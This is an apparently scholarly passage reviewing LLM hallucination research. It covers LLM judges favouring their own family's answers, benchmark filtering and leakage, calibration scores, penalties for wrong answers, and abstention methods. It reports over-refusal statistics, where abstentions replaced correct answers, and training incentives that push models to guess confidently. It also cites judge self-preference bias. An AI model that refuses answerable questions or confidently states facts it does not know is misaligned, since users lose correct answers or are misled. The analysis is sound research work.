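A judge may also prefer answers from its own developer's models. This is hard to measure because those answers may be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, choose between pairs of answers to 194 prompts. Qwen's answers were the strongest, so the other judges liked them too, and Yi's were the weakest. A simple comparison of how often each judge preferred its own family did not account for these differences in quality, and suggested that Qwen was biased by 16 points and Yi not at all.

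Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same answers. Qwen's judge preferred Qwen's answers 62% of the time, while the other three judges preferred them 54% of the time. This gap, which measures a judge's bias toward its own model's answers, was 7.6 percentage points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Familiarity may explain part of the bias, because the judges could more easily predict text from their own model family.

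Not every model favors its own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores, two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores. Both papers measured general preferences, not factual accuracy. In the original FACTS Grounding test, Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average, although this simple average can also reflect real differences in quality.

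Differences in strictness were much larger. On the public prompts, before the check for evasive answers, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 69% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 65% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with GPT-4o, which is also an OpenAI model.

Averaging scores from several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's bias towards models from its own company. FACTS Grounding v2 uses one judge from Google and one from OpenAI, so if either scored its own company's models three points too high, their average would rise by 1.5 points. That could change the order of models with close scores, such as GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%), but it would not explain their lead of about seven points over Claude 4.5 Opus. Any such bias would put models from Anthropic and xAI at a disadvantage, because neither company has a model among the judges.

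A panel of automated graders doesn't help with mistakes that its members share. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges that covers qualities such as naturalness and safety, the five best judges agreed more with each other (a kappa of 0.46) than with people (0.28). Their majority vote did slightly worse than the best judge alone, and larger panels did worse still. Tamber and colleagues also found majority votes less accurate than a single judge on FaithBench, with a balanced accuracy of about 80%, compared with 84% for o3-mini alone.

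### Wrong reference answers

Even a perfect judge can't correct for wrong reference answers like those in SimpleQA, and filtering out easy questions makes this problem worse. In FACTS Parametric, the difficulty filter compared five models' answers with draft answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a draft was wrong, a model that knew the right answer would not match it, so the filter would probably keep the question.

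Suppose that 200 of 10,000 candidate questions have wrong draft answers, and that all five models miss the same 20% of the other 9,800. The filter keeps those 1,960 sound questions and nearly all of the 200 faulty ones, so the share with wrong answers rises from 2% to about 9%. In FACTS Parametric, the human check came after this step, which is the right order. In FACTS Search, the last filter came after the human check, so any wrong answers the raters had missed would make up a larger share of the final set.

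### Leaked questions

If a benchmark's questions and answers enter a model's training data, the model's score may reflect memorization. MonperrusBench is easy to leak because the paper describing it prints Monperrus's correct birth year, doctoral university and supervisor. A model trained on that paper could avoid several of the errors without becoming more reliable about anyone else.

Keeping some questions private reduces the risk that a model has trained on the whole test, and a model that does much better on the public half may have trained on that half. But scores on the two halves can differ for other reasons. When Jacovi and colleagues released FACTS Grounding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 82% on the public prompts and 77% on the private ones, although its developer could not yet have trained on either. A five-point gap is therefore weak evidence of leakage. Private questions are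 also not entirely secret, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the questions there.

### Sampling error and selection

Published margins of error usually account only for the choice of questions. Cheng and colleagues give Gemini 3 Pro's grounding score as 69.0%, plus or minus 2.1 points. That margin estimates how much the score might change if the same judges graded a different set of similar prompts. It doesn't include the judges' errors, which made the margin about 14 points in the worked example. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the margin from question choice but leaves the judges' bias unchanged.

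A larger sample also can't correct for how testers chose the questions, as with the difficulty filter in FACTS Parametric. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, and the filter keeps only the 100 that all five of its models would get wrong. If a newer model gets 40 of those wrong, its error rate on the benchmark is 40%. The benchmark leaves out the other 900 questions. If the model gets 2% of those wrong, its error rate across all 1,000 is 5.8%, and if it gets 10% of them wrong, the rate is 13%.

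## Calibration and the trade-off between caution and usefulness

A model can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions, but it will also withhold some correct answers. How many it withholds depends on how well it can separate likely errors from likely correct answers. Separating them requires a confidence score, an estimate of the chance that a particular answer is correct.

### Where confidence scores come from

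The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the percentage as text, just like the rest of the reply. Terven and colleagues cite earlier research that found these percentages are often too high.

If the developer makes token probabilities available, software can use those instead. Terven and colleagues show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compare the model's scores for the tokens "True" and "False". If z is the score for "True" minus the score for "False", the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so a z of 0 gives 50% and a z of 2 gives 88%.

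Software can also ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Comparing the exact words would understate the agreement, because "1889" and "It opened in 1889" are the same answer. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by first grouping the answers by meaning. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose we ask a model ten times when the Eiffel Tower opened. Six answers give 1889, three give 1887 and one gives 1900. The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they all differed, so a high value means low confidence.

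Measures of agreement can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. Hintsanen tested a filter that averages three measures: agreement among three samples, stability when the question is rephrased, and overlap with the supplied text. The filter blocks an answer if the average is below 0.45. On ten questions where two supplied sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o should have abstained, but the filter let seven of its answers through. The model had picked one source's answer and kept repeating it, so the average was high enough to pass.

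### Calibration error and the Brier score

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, just as it should rain on 80% of the days for which a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. To measure how far a model is from this, testers sort its answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If group b has n_b of the N answers, then:

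expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't use groups. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose Models X and Y each answer ten questions and get five right. Model X is 90% confident in five answers, four of which are right, and 50% confident in the other five, one of which is right. Model Y is 50% confident in all ten of its answers.

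| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.20 | **0** |
| Brier score | **0.21** | 0.25 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | **80%** | 50% |
| Error rate if it answers every question | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate if it answers only half | **20%** | about 50% |

Ties count as half in the third row. Model Y is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which questions to skip. Model X is overconfident in both groups, but withholding its less confident answers cuts its error rate from 50% to 20%.

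Model X's overconfidence is also easy to correct. If software relabels 90% as 80% and 50% as 20%, the calibration error falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.16. Terven and colleagues make this kind of correction by replacing z in their formula with αz + β and choosing α and β to fit 500 questions with known answers. If α is positive, this changes the percentages but not their order, so the model still makes the same errors when it answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about.

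The last two rows of the table are points on a curve of error against coverage. To draw the whole curve, a tester lowers the model's confidence threshold for answering step by step and plots the error rate among attempted questions against coverage. Researchers call this error rate selective risk. A lower curve is better because the model makes fewer errors for the same number of answers.

### Why pretraining produces errors

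A model's confidence matters partly because the model can learn to produce false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some false statements are a natural result of pretraining, even if the training text contains no errors. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and it produces a base model.

They compare writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of errors. The base model can take this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

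error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from false statements that the model accepts. Errors make up half of the test and are all equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/(2|E|). The model accepts a false statement only if it would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is twice as much. A similar argument covers valid statements that the model rejects, and the last two terms are corrections for that case. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The term δ is a weak measure of miscalibration because it compares the model's text probabilities with the training text at a single threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's predictions if δ were large.

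Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so a good model rarely misspells words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen someone's birthday can't distinguish the right date from the wrong ones. If it gives a date, the date will usually be wrong.

How often a base model gets facts wrong depends on how many facts are missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the facts that appear there exactly once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that the sample missed. They find that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These aren't necessarily the birthdays it saw once, since the 20% is an estimate of how often it will meet facts it never saw.

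The precise bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This term is about 90 percentage points for 10,000 examples, which makes the bound useless, but only 1.5 percentage points for 100 million. The theorem also assumes that the facts are random and unrelated, and that each can be stated in only one way.

The result applies only to calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that one could build a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in their sense because it wouldn't reproduce the distribution of its training text.

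### A penalty that makes abstention worthwhile

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after this training because most benchmarks measure accuracy, which gives even an unlikely guess a higher expected score than an abstention. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6.

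They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering is better than abstaining when:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty therefore makes answering worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. With t = 0 there is no penalty, and the score is ordinary accuracy. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, as in the net score. Thresholds of 75% and 90% give penalties of 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, apparently by mistake.)

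The table applies these penalties to the three hypothetical models from the section on short answers, with scores per 100 questions.

| Penalty | Threshold | Model A | Model B | Model C | A model that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | **50** | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 | **20** | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −85 | −20 | **0** | **0** |
| 9 | 90% | −355 | −140 | −30 | **0** |

Model C is right on 75% of the questions it attempts, so with a threshold of 75% its gains and losses cancel out. A model outscores one that never answers, at any threshold, only if its accuracy on attempted questions is above that threshold.

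### o4-mini and GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The reasoning version of GPT-5 mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 52%. o4-mini was two points more accurate, but its net score (right minus wrong) was −51, compared with −4 for GPT-5 mini.

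The same four researchers developed the argument further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which *Nature* published in April 2026. The paper keeps the main theorem and the birthday example, so it is evidently a later version of the 2025 paper. It mainly adds experiments in which the prompt states how the grader will score the answer, which the researchers call an open rubric.

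One experiment repeats the SimpleQA comparison, with and without a statement that abstaining earns nothing.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Usual | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | Usual | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models guessed, GPT-5 mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so its lower accuracy with the usual prompt came from caution, not from knowing less. Most of that caution was justified. When told to guess, GPT-5 mini attempted another 61.7% of the questions, but the share it answered correctly rose by only 5.8 points. Only about 9% of the additional answers were therefore right, compared with about 43% of the answers it gave with the usual prompt.

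### How accuracy can discourage a useful technique

In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The table shows the effect on SimpleQA when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The error rates are calculated from the published scores with penalties of 0 and 1.

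| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The technique reduced the number of correct answers for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it reduced the number of errors by more. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed about 19 errors and about ten correct answers per 100 questions, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is more than about half the credit for a correct answer.

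When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the technique improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including 0. At a penalty of 0, however, Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better answer when the two disagreed, instead of abstaining. Part of the improvement there therefore comes from switching to a method that never abstains. The switch is reasonable for a technique that adapts to the stakes, but abstaining can still lower the score when only accuracy counts.

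The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but stating the penalty didn't make them cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than they would have scored by refusing every question.

### Objections and replies

The strategic argument proves that guessing maximises accuracy, but not how much hallucination results from developers pursuing high accuracy scores. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and it released GPT-5 mini, a cautious model, even though most leaderboards penalise caution. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, can favour long and confident answers over accurate ones. Changing the leaderboards might therefore remove only part of the pressure to guess.

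Kalai and colleagues argue that the main benchmarks must change, and that adding better tests for hallucination isn't enough, because a few such tests can't offset the many benchmarks that penalise abstention.

A practical difficulty with open rubrics is that users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing in ordinary conversations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests without a stated rubric could use penalties suited to the context, but someone would then have to decide how harmful each error is. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than overstating how many people a lift can carry. A fixed penalty of 1 ignores this difference, though they consider it arguably better than no penalty.

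The three grades also leave out much of what a careful person does when uncertain. Someone who knows only that a birthday is in autumn can say so, and a biographer can omit a doubtful date. Kalai and colleagues describe the grades as deliberately simple and would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

Some benchmarks already report calibration error, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions on which most models had calibration errors above 70%. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error can't replace a measure of hallucination. A model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would have no calibration error. One that gave only right answers with 0% confidence would never hallucinate but would have the maximum calibration error.

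People also disagree about whether hallucinations are inevitable. OpenAI says they are not, because a model can abstain. It adds that even a model with perfect search and reasoning would sometimes need to abstain, because some questions have no available answer. A small model may find its limits more easily than a large one. In OpenAI's example, a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. IBM's publication IBM Think reports that Kate Soule, who manages the company's Granite models, expects that there will always be hallucinations and that developers will need other tools to catch them. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI is describing what a system could do in principle and Soule is describing what useful systems will do in practice.

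Developers could also change pretraining. Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, told IBM Think that training could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. But he warned that this might reduce overall performance, since nobody fully understands why the current objective works so well.

### Moving along the curve or improving it

A penalty can make a model abstain more without making it any better at recognising its errors. The three hypothetical models show the difference, because they could be a single model with three confidence thresholds. Suppose its confidence sorts the 1,000 questions like this:

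| Group | Questions | Correct if attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| Fairly confident | 400 | 250 (62.5%) |
| Least confident | 350 | 100 (29%) |
| Never attempted | 50 | – |

With a strict threshold, the model answers only the first group of questions and gets Model C's results. With looser thresholds, it answers the first two groups and gets Model B's results, or the first three and gets Model A's. Moving from A to B prevents 250 errors but loses 100 correct answers. Moving from B to C prevents 150 more errors but loses another 250 correct answers. The model has the same stored information in all three cases, and its results lie on the same curve of error against coverage.

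Suppose a Model D would also get 500 right if it attempted 950 questions, but its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, so its 600 most confident answers include 480 correct ones. It has the same coverage as Model B, but its error rate on attempted questions is 20% instead of 33%. This better curve helps users whether errors do little harm or a lot. A model can also improve its curve by learning more facts.

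*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) points out that when an experiment changes a model's incentives, a change in accuracy could reflect a change in ability or only a different threshold for answering. To separate the two, a tester can compare error rates at the same coverage. The SimpleQA results don't allow this comparison for o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, because o4-mini abstained on less than 3% of questions with either prompt. They show that GPT-5 mini was more cautious, but not how o4-mini would have performed if it had answered only the third of questions it was most confident about.

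### What abstention methods gain and lose

Terven and colleagues compared two ways of improving decisions about whether to answer, using the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. The first trained the model itself with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide whether to release each answer. They trained the selector on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions, with each answer marked right or wrong.

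The selector was compared with a filter based on the model's own "True" and "False" scores, using 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. It raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 1,000 questions, that means about 264 correct answers instead of 156, with roughly 45 errors in both cases. A stricter threshold would have reduced coverage, so the improvement came from the selector having learned to recognise correct answers better than the original scores did.

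The gain didn't carry over fully to other questions. On NQ-Open, which uses real search queries, the selector still did better than the filter but scored below 0, the score for always abstaining. Terven and colleagues had calibrated the selector on TriviaQA and didn't adjust it for NQ-Open. The reinforcement learning runs produced no consistent gains on either dataset, though the computing budget was small. Terven and colleagues graded by exact match, which can reject valid answers, but a partial human review supported the TriviaQA result.

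Şenol tested a method that needs no training. The model lists the pieces of information it needs for a question and gives each a confidence score. It answers if the average score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. This takes three model calls per question instead of one. The table compares the method with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, using average results for 11 models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

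| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.9% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Threshold 0.50 | 83.6% | 10.9% | 5.5% |
| Threshold 0.80 | 83.2% | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| Threshold 0.90 | 78.7% | 8.9% | 12.4% |

Şenol emphasises that the strictest setting reduces wrong answers by about a third, from 13.1% to 8.9%. But per 100 questions, it prevents about four errors and loses about eight correct answers, so it is worthwhile only if an error does about twice as much harm as a correct answer does good. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 is even worse, because it loses almost three correct answers for each error it prevents. The method still does better than chance, since abstaining on a random 12.4% of questions would prevent fewer than two errors and lose almost 11 correct answers.

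About two thirds of the abstentions at the strictest setting were over-refusals, meaning they replaced answers that would have been right. For GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, the share was about 9%. An over-refusal rate, like an error rate, depends on how difficult the questions are, so this gap doesn't mean that GPT-5 mini was seven times better at choosing when to abstain. Şenol's models could answer about 87% of the TruthfulQA questions, so even a well-chosen abstention was fairly likely to replace a correct answer. GPT-5 mini could answer about 22% of the SimpleQA questions, so almost any abstention would probably prevent an error.

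Training can address over-refusal directly. Siddiqui and colleagues train a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned numbers that goes before the user's question and leaves the model itself unchanged. For Gemma 3 12B, the prompt has about 1.2 million adjustable numbers, or 0.009% of the model's total. Training penalises false answers throughout. It first rewards "I don't know", then gradually shifts the reward to the true answer so that the model doesn't become too reluctant to answer. A separate set of 27,000 factual questions helps preserve what the model can already answer. They report a generally better F-score than with written instructions or asking the model to reason, but this combined score doesn't show how many correct answers the model loses.

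Reporting over-refusals separately is more useful to someone choosing a threshold, because the harm an abstention does depends on what happens next. Şenol compares a justified abstention to a doctor referring a patient to a specialist, but a user who has no other source to consult goes without an answer.

### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Most research on abstention looks only at a model's inputs and outputs. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal computations of ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It uses questions with no definite answer, questions about documents that lack the necessary information, and answerable questions for comparison.

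Nguyen and colleagues calculate a "commit-abstain margin" from the model's scores for the first token of its reply. The margin is the highest score among tokens that would begin an ordinary answer minus the highest score among those that would begin a phrase such as "I don't know". If the margin is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

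An answerable question had a higher margin than an unanswerable one about 81% of the time. But on average, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about which questions are unanswerable but often don't use it. They therefore describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than knowledge.

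To find the parts of the network responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which moves information between tokens, and each feed-forward sublayer, which processes tokens separately. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to open all the gates, and in a separate run to close them all. The components whose gates resisted this pressure were important to the decision. They made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components, and the researchers call them the Commit-Abstain Circuit. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and often too weakly to reverse the decision.

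When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the later components by a factor of 1,000, the models still answered almost as many unanswerable questions as before. A small classifier that used the activity of the whole circuit made decisions that were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those based on the margin alone, and it produced 2.5 times fewer unnecessary abstentions. A stricter threshold would have increased unnecessary abstentions, so the improvement is evidence that the circuit contains useful information that the margin loses.

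It is less clear what that information represents. As with the SelfAware benchmark, a classifier may partly detect differences in style or vocabulary between the two kinds of question. Nguyen and colleagues report that the gains transferred to benchmarks the classifier hadn't trained on, so a quirk of one dataset is a less likely explanation. The three main sets also don't include questions that have a definite but obscure answer the model never learned, such as an ordinary person's birthday. The circuit may therefore explain why a model answers a question that nobody could answer from the information given, but not why it invents the kind of fact that Kalai and colleagues' theory describes.

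## Why strong reasoning does not ensure factual grounding

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which has made them much better at mathematics and programming. These steps sometimes also help a model detect that it lacks a fact or that a document doesn't support a claim, but some models that reason well still do badly on tests of factuality and grounding. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning itself causes this.

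### Good at one test, bad at another

In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues published FACTS results for 15 models on four kinds of task. The table gives the accuracy of seven of these models.

| Model | Supplied documents | Images | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 46.1% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 46.9% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 44.1% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
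| o3 | 36.2% | 39.9% | 57.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 40.1% | 51.5% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 41.0% | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 34.5% | 20.5% | 66.2% |

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, while its GPT-4.1 answers directly. On questions answered with a search engine, many of which require several facts in sequence, o3 scored ten points higher than GPT-4.1, and it also did better when answering from memory. When answering from supplied documents, it scored nine points lower, with a margin of error of about two points on each score. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, had the lowest search score of all 15 models but almost twice o3's score on documents. It was one of the two judges for the document test, but a judge's bias towards its own answers is usually a few points, and its lead over o3 was 34 points.

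Across all 15 models, the correlation is only 0.18 between search and document scores, and 0.33 between memory and document scores. Fifteen models are too few for precise estimates, but how well a model answers search questions clearly doesn't predict how well it reports a document. Reasoning doesn't prevent good grounding, since two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were among the best on documents.

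Jackson and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared models' net scores on AA-Omniscience with their scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten tests of mathematics, coding, science and other skills. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but had poor net scores, because they often gave wrong answers when they didn't know the right one. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, had one of the better net scores. Jackson and colleagues consider it better suited to factual questions than Kimi K2 Thinking, which is more capable overall. Llama's size may have helped, because larger models recall more facts, though they don't reliably have lower hallucination rates.

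The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that in March 2026 Grok 4.20 scored 48 on the index with reasoning on, compared with 57 for the two leaders. But it gave wrong answers to only 22% of the AA-Omniscience questions it didn't answer correctly, the lowest rate of any model at that point. The index by then included two measures from AA-Omniscience, so the two results aren't fully independent.

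People often cite the PersonQA results in OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more. PersonQA is a set of questions about people.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

If these are percentages of all questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers per 100 than the older o1 and 17 more false ones. That leaves 37 questions per 100 unaccounted for with o1 and eight with o3, so o3 probably guessed more often. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, cite this system card as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models. But o1, o3 and o4-mini are all reasoning models, so comparing them can't establish that.

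### Facts that no amount of reasoning can supply

A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can multiply two numbers that did not appear together in its training data. But it has to recall or look up who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*, because the name can't be derived from rules. If the name was never in its training data, more reasoning steps without a lookup can only produce a more elaborate guess.

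Results for Claude Fable 5.1 fit this explanation. Artificial Analysis reports that the model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 was 68% at its highest reasoning setting and 67% at the second highest. Both settings allow a lot of reasoning, though, so the results don't show how accurate the model would be without any.

Reasoning can still help a model use facts it has stored. Jung and Gonen cite research suggesting that the extra tokens generated during reasoning help models retrieve such facts. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models as hallucination detectors, with thinking on and off. On one dataset, thinking helped them find and correct false passages. The models used the intermediate steps to check dates, places and affiliations against what they could recall. If a biography says someone graduated from a university in 1850, for example, a model that recalls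 the university opened in 1890 can catch the mistake. On another dataset, thinking helped the models catch more errors but also made them less likely to say they were uncertain.

Thinking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares Qwen3's answers to the same TriviaQA questions with thinking on and off, and calls these changes from right to wrong "thinking-induced hallucination". As in the pushback tests, average accuracy would hide these errors, because the answers that thinking corrects offset them. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since answers can also differ between two runs with thinking off.

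### Training that never rewards "I don't know"

Developers often teach reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and training makes successful attempts more likely. If every problem has an answer, "I don't know" never earns a reward, so guessing always scores at least as well.

Song and colleagues tested the effect of this training on four small open-weight models, using about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Each problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They measured how often the models gave that reply to unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave it for 30% of the unanswerable word problems in the UMWP dataset before training and 8% afterward. The other three models also gave it less often after training.

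A second version of the experiment replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table shows how often each model abstained on UMWP and on unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located.

| Model | UMWP, ordinary training | UMWP, with 10% unanswerable | SelfAware, ordinary training | SelfAware, with 10% unanswerable |
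|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The change worked for the three larger models, while the smallest needed a mix with 30% unanswerable problems. The change also lowered accuracy somewhat on problems that do have answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on a small set of competition problems. These results are strong evidence that the loss of abstention comes from what the training rewards, since the models still learned to reason when the reward changed.

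Song and colleagues also argue that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, but the reward doesn't teach this directly. Let u be the chance that a problem is unanswerable and p the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. A model earns (1 − u)p on average if it answers and u if it abstains. With u = 0.4 and p = 0.5, answering earns 0.3 and abstaining earns 0.4. But a question about someone's birthday always has an answer, so u is 0, and a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. The training therefore rewards a model for noticing that a question lacks information, but not for admitting that it can't recall a fact.

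The 99% result on SelfAware also needs a control. All the answerable test questions were mathematics problems, so the experiment wouldn't have shown whether the model had started replying "I don't know" to factual questions in general.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem across many more subjects. They gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer definitively. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions have false premises, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The researchers also took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question.

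To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on questions that called for it. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made them more accurate on ordinary problems. F1 scores, which also penalise unnecessary abstentions, showed the same trend.

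More reasoning did not reliably make models abstain more. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy rose, but its abstention fell on UMWP and did not improve on problems adapted from another set of word problems. Results for o1 at different effort settings were mixed. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. A prompt listing the situations in which to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, with little loss of precision, so the behaviour can be at least partly adjusted after training.

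AbstentionBench has two weaknesses as evidence about today's reasoning models. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly assessed about 88% of a human-labelled sample, but the sample came from two non-reasoning models, and the judge's error rate may differ on reasoning models. More importantly, both reasoning models in the comparison learned by imitating worked solutions, without the reinforcement learning that their successors typically receive. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes evidence that either kind of training alone tends to increase hallucination, while a full sequence of both can reduce it.

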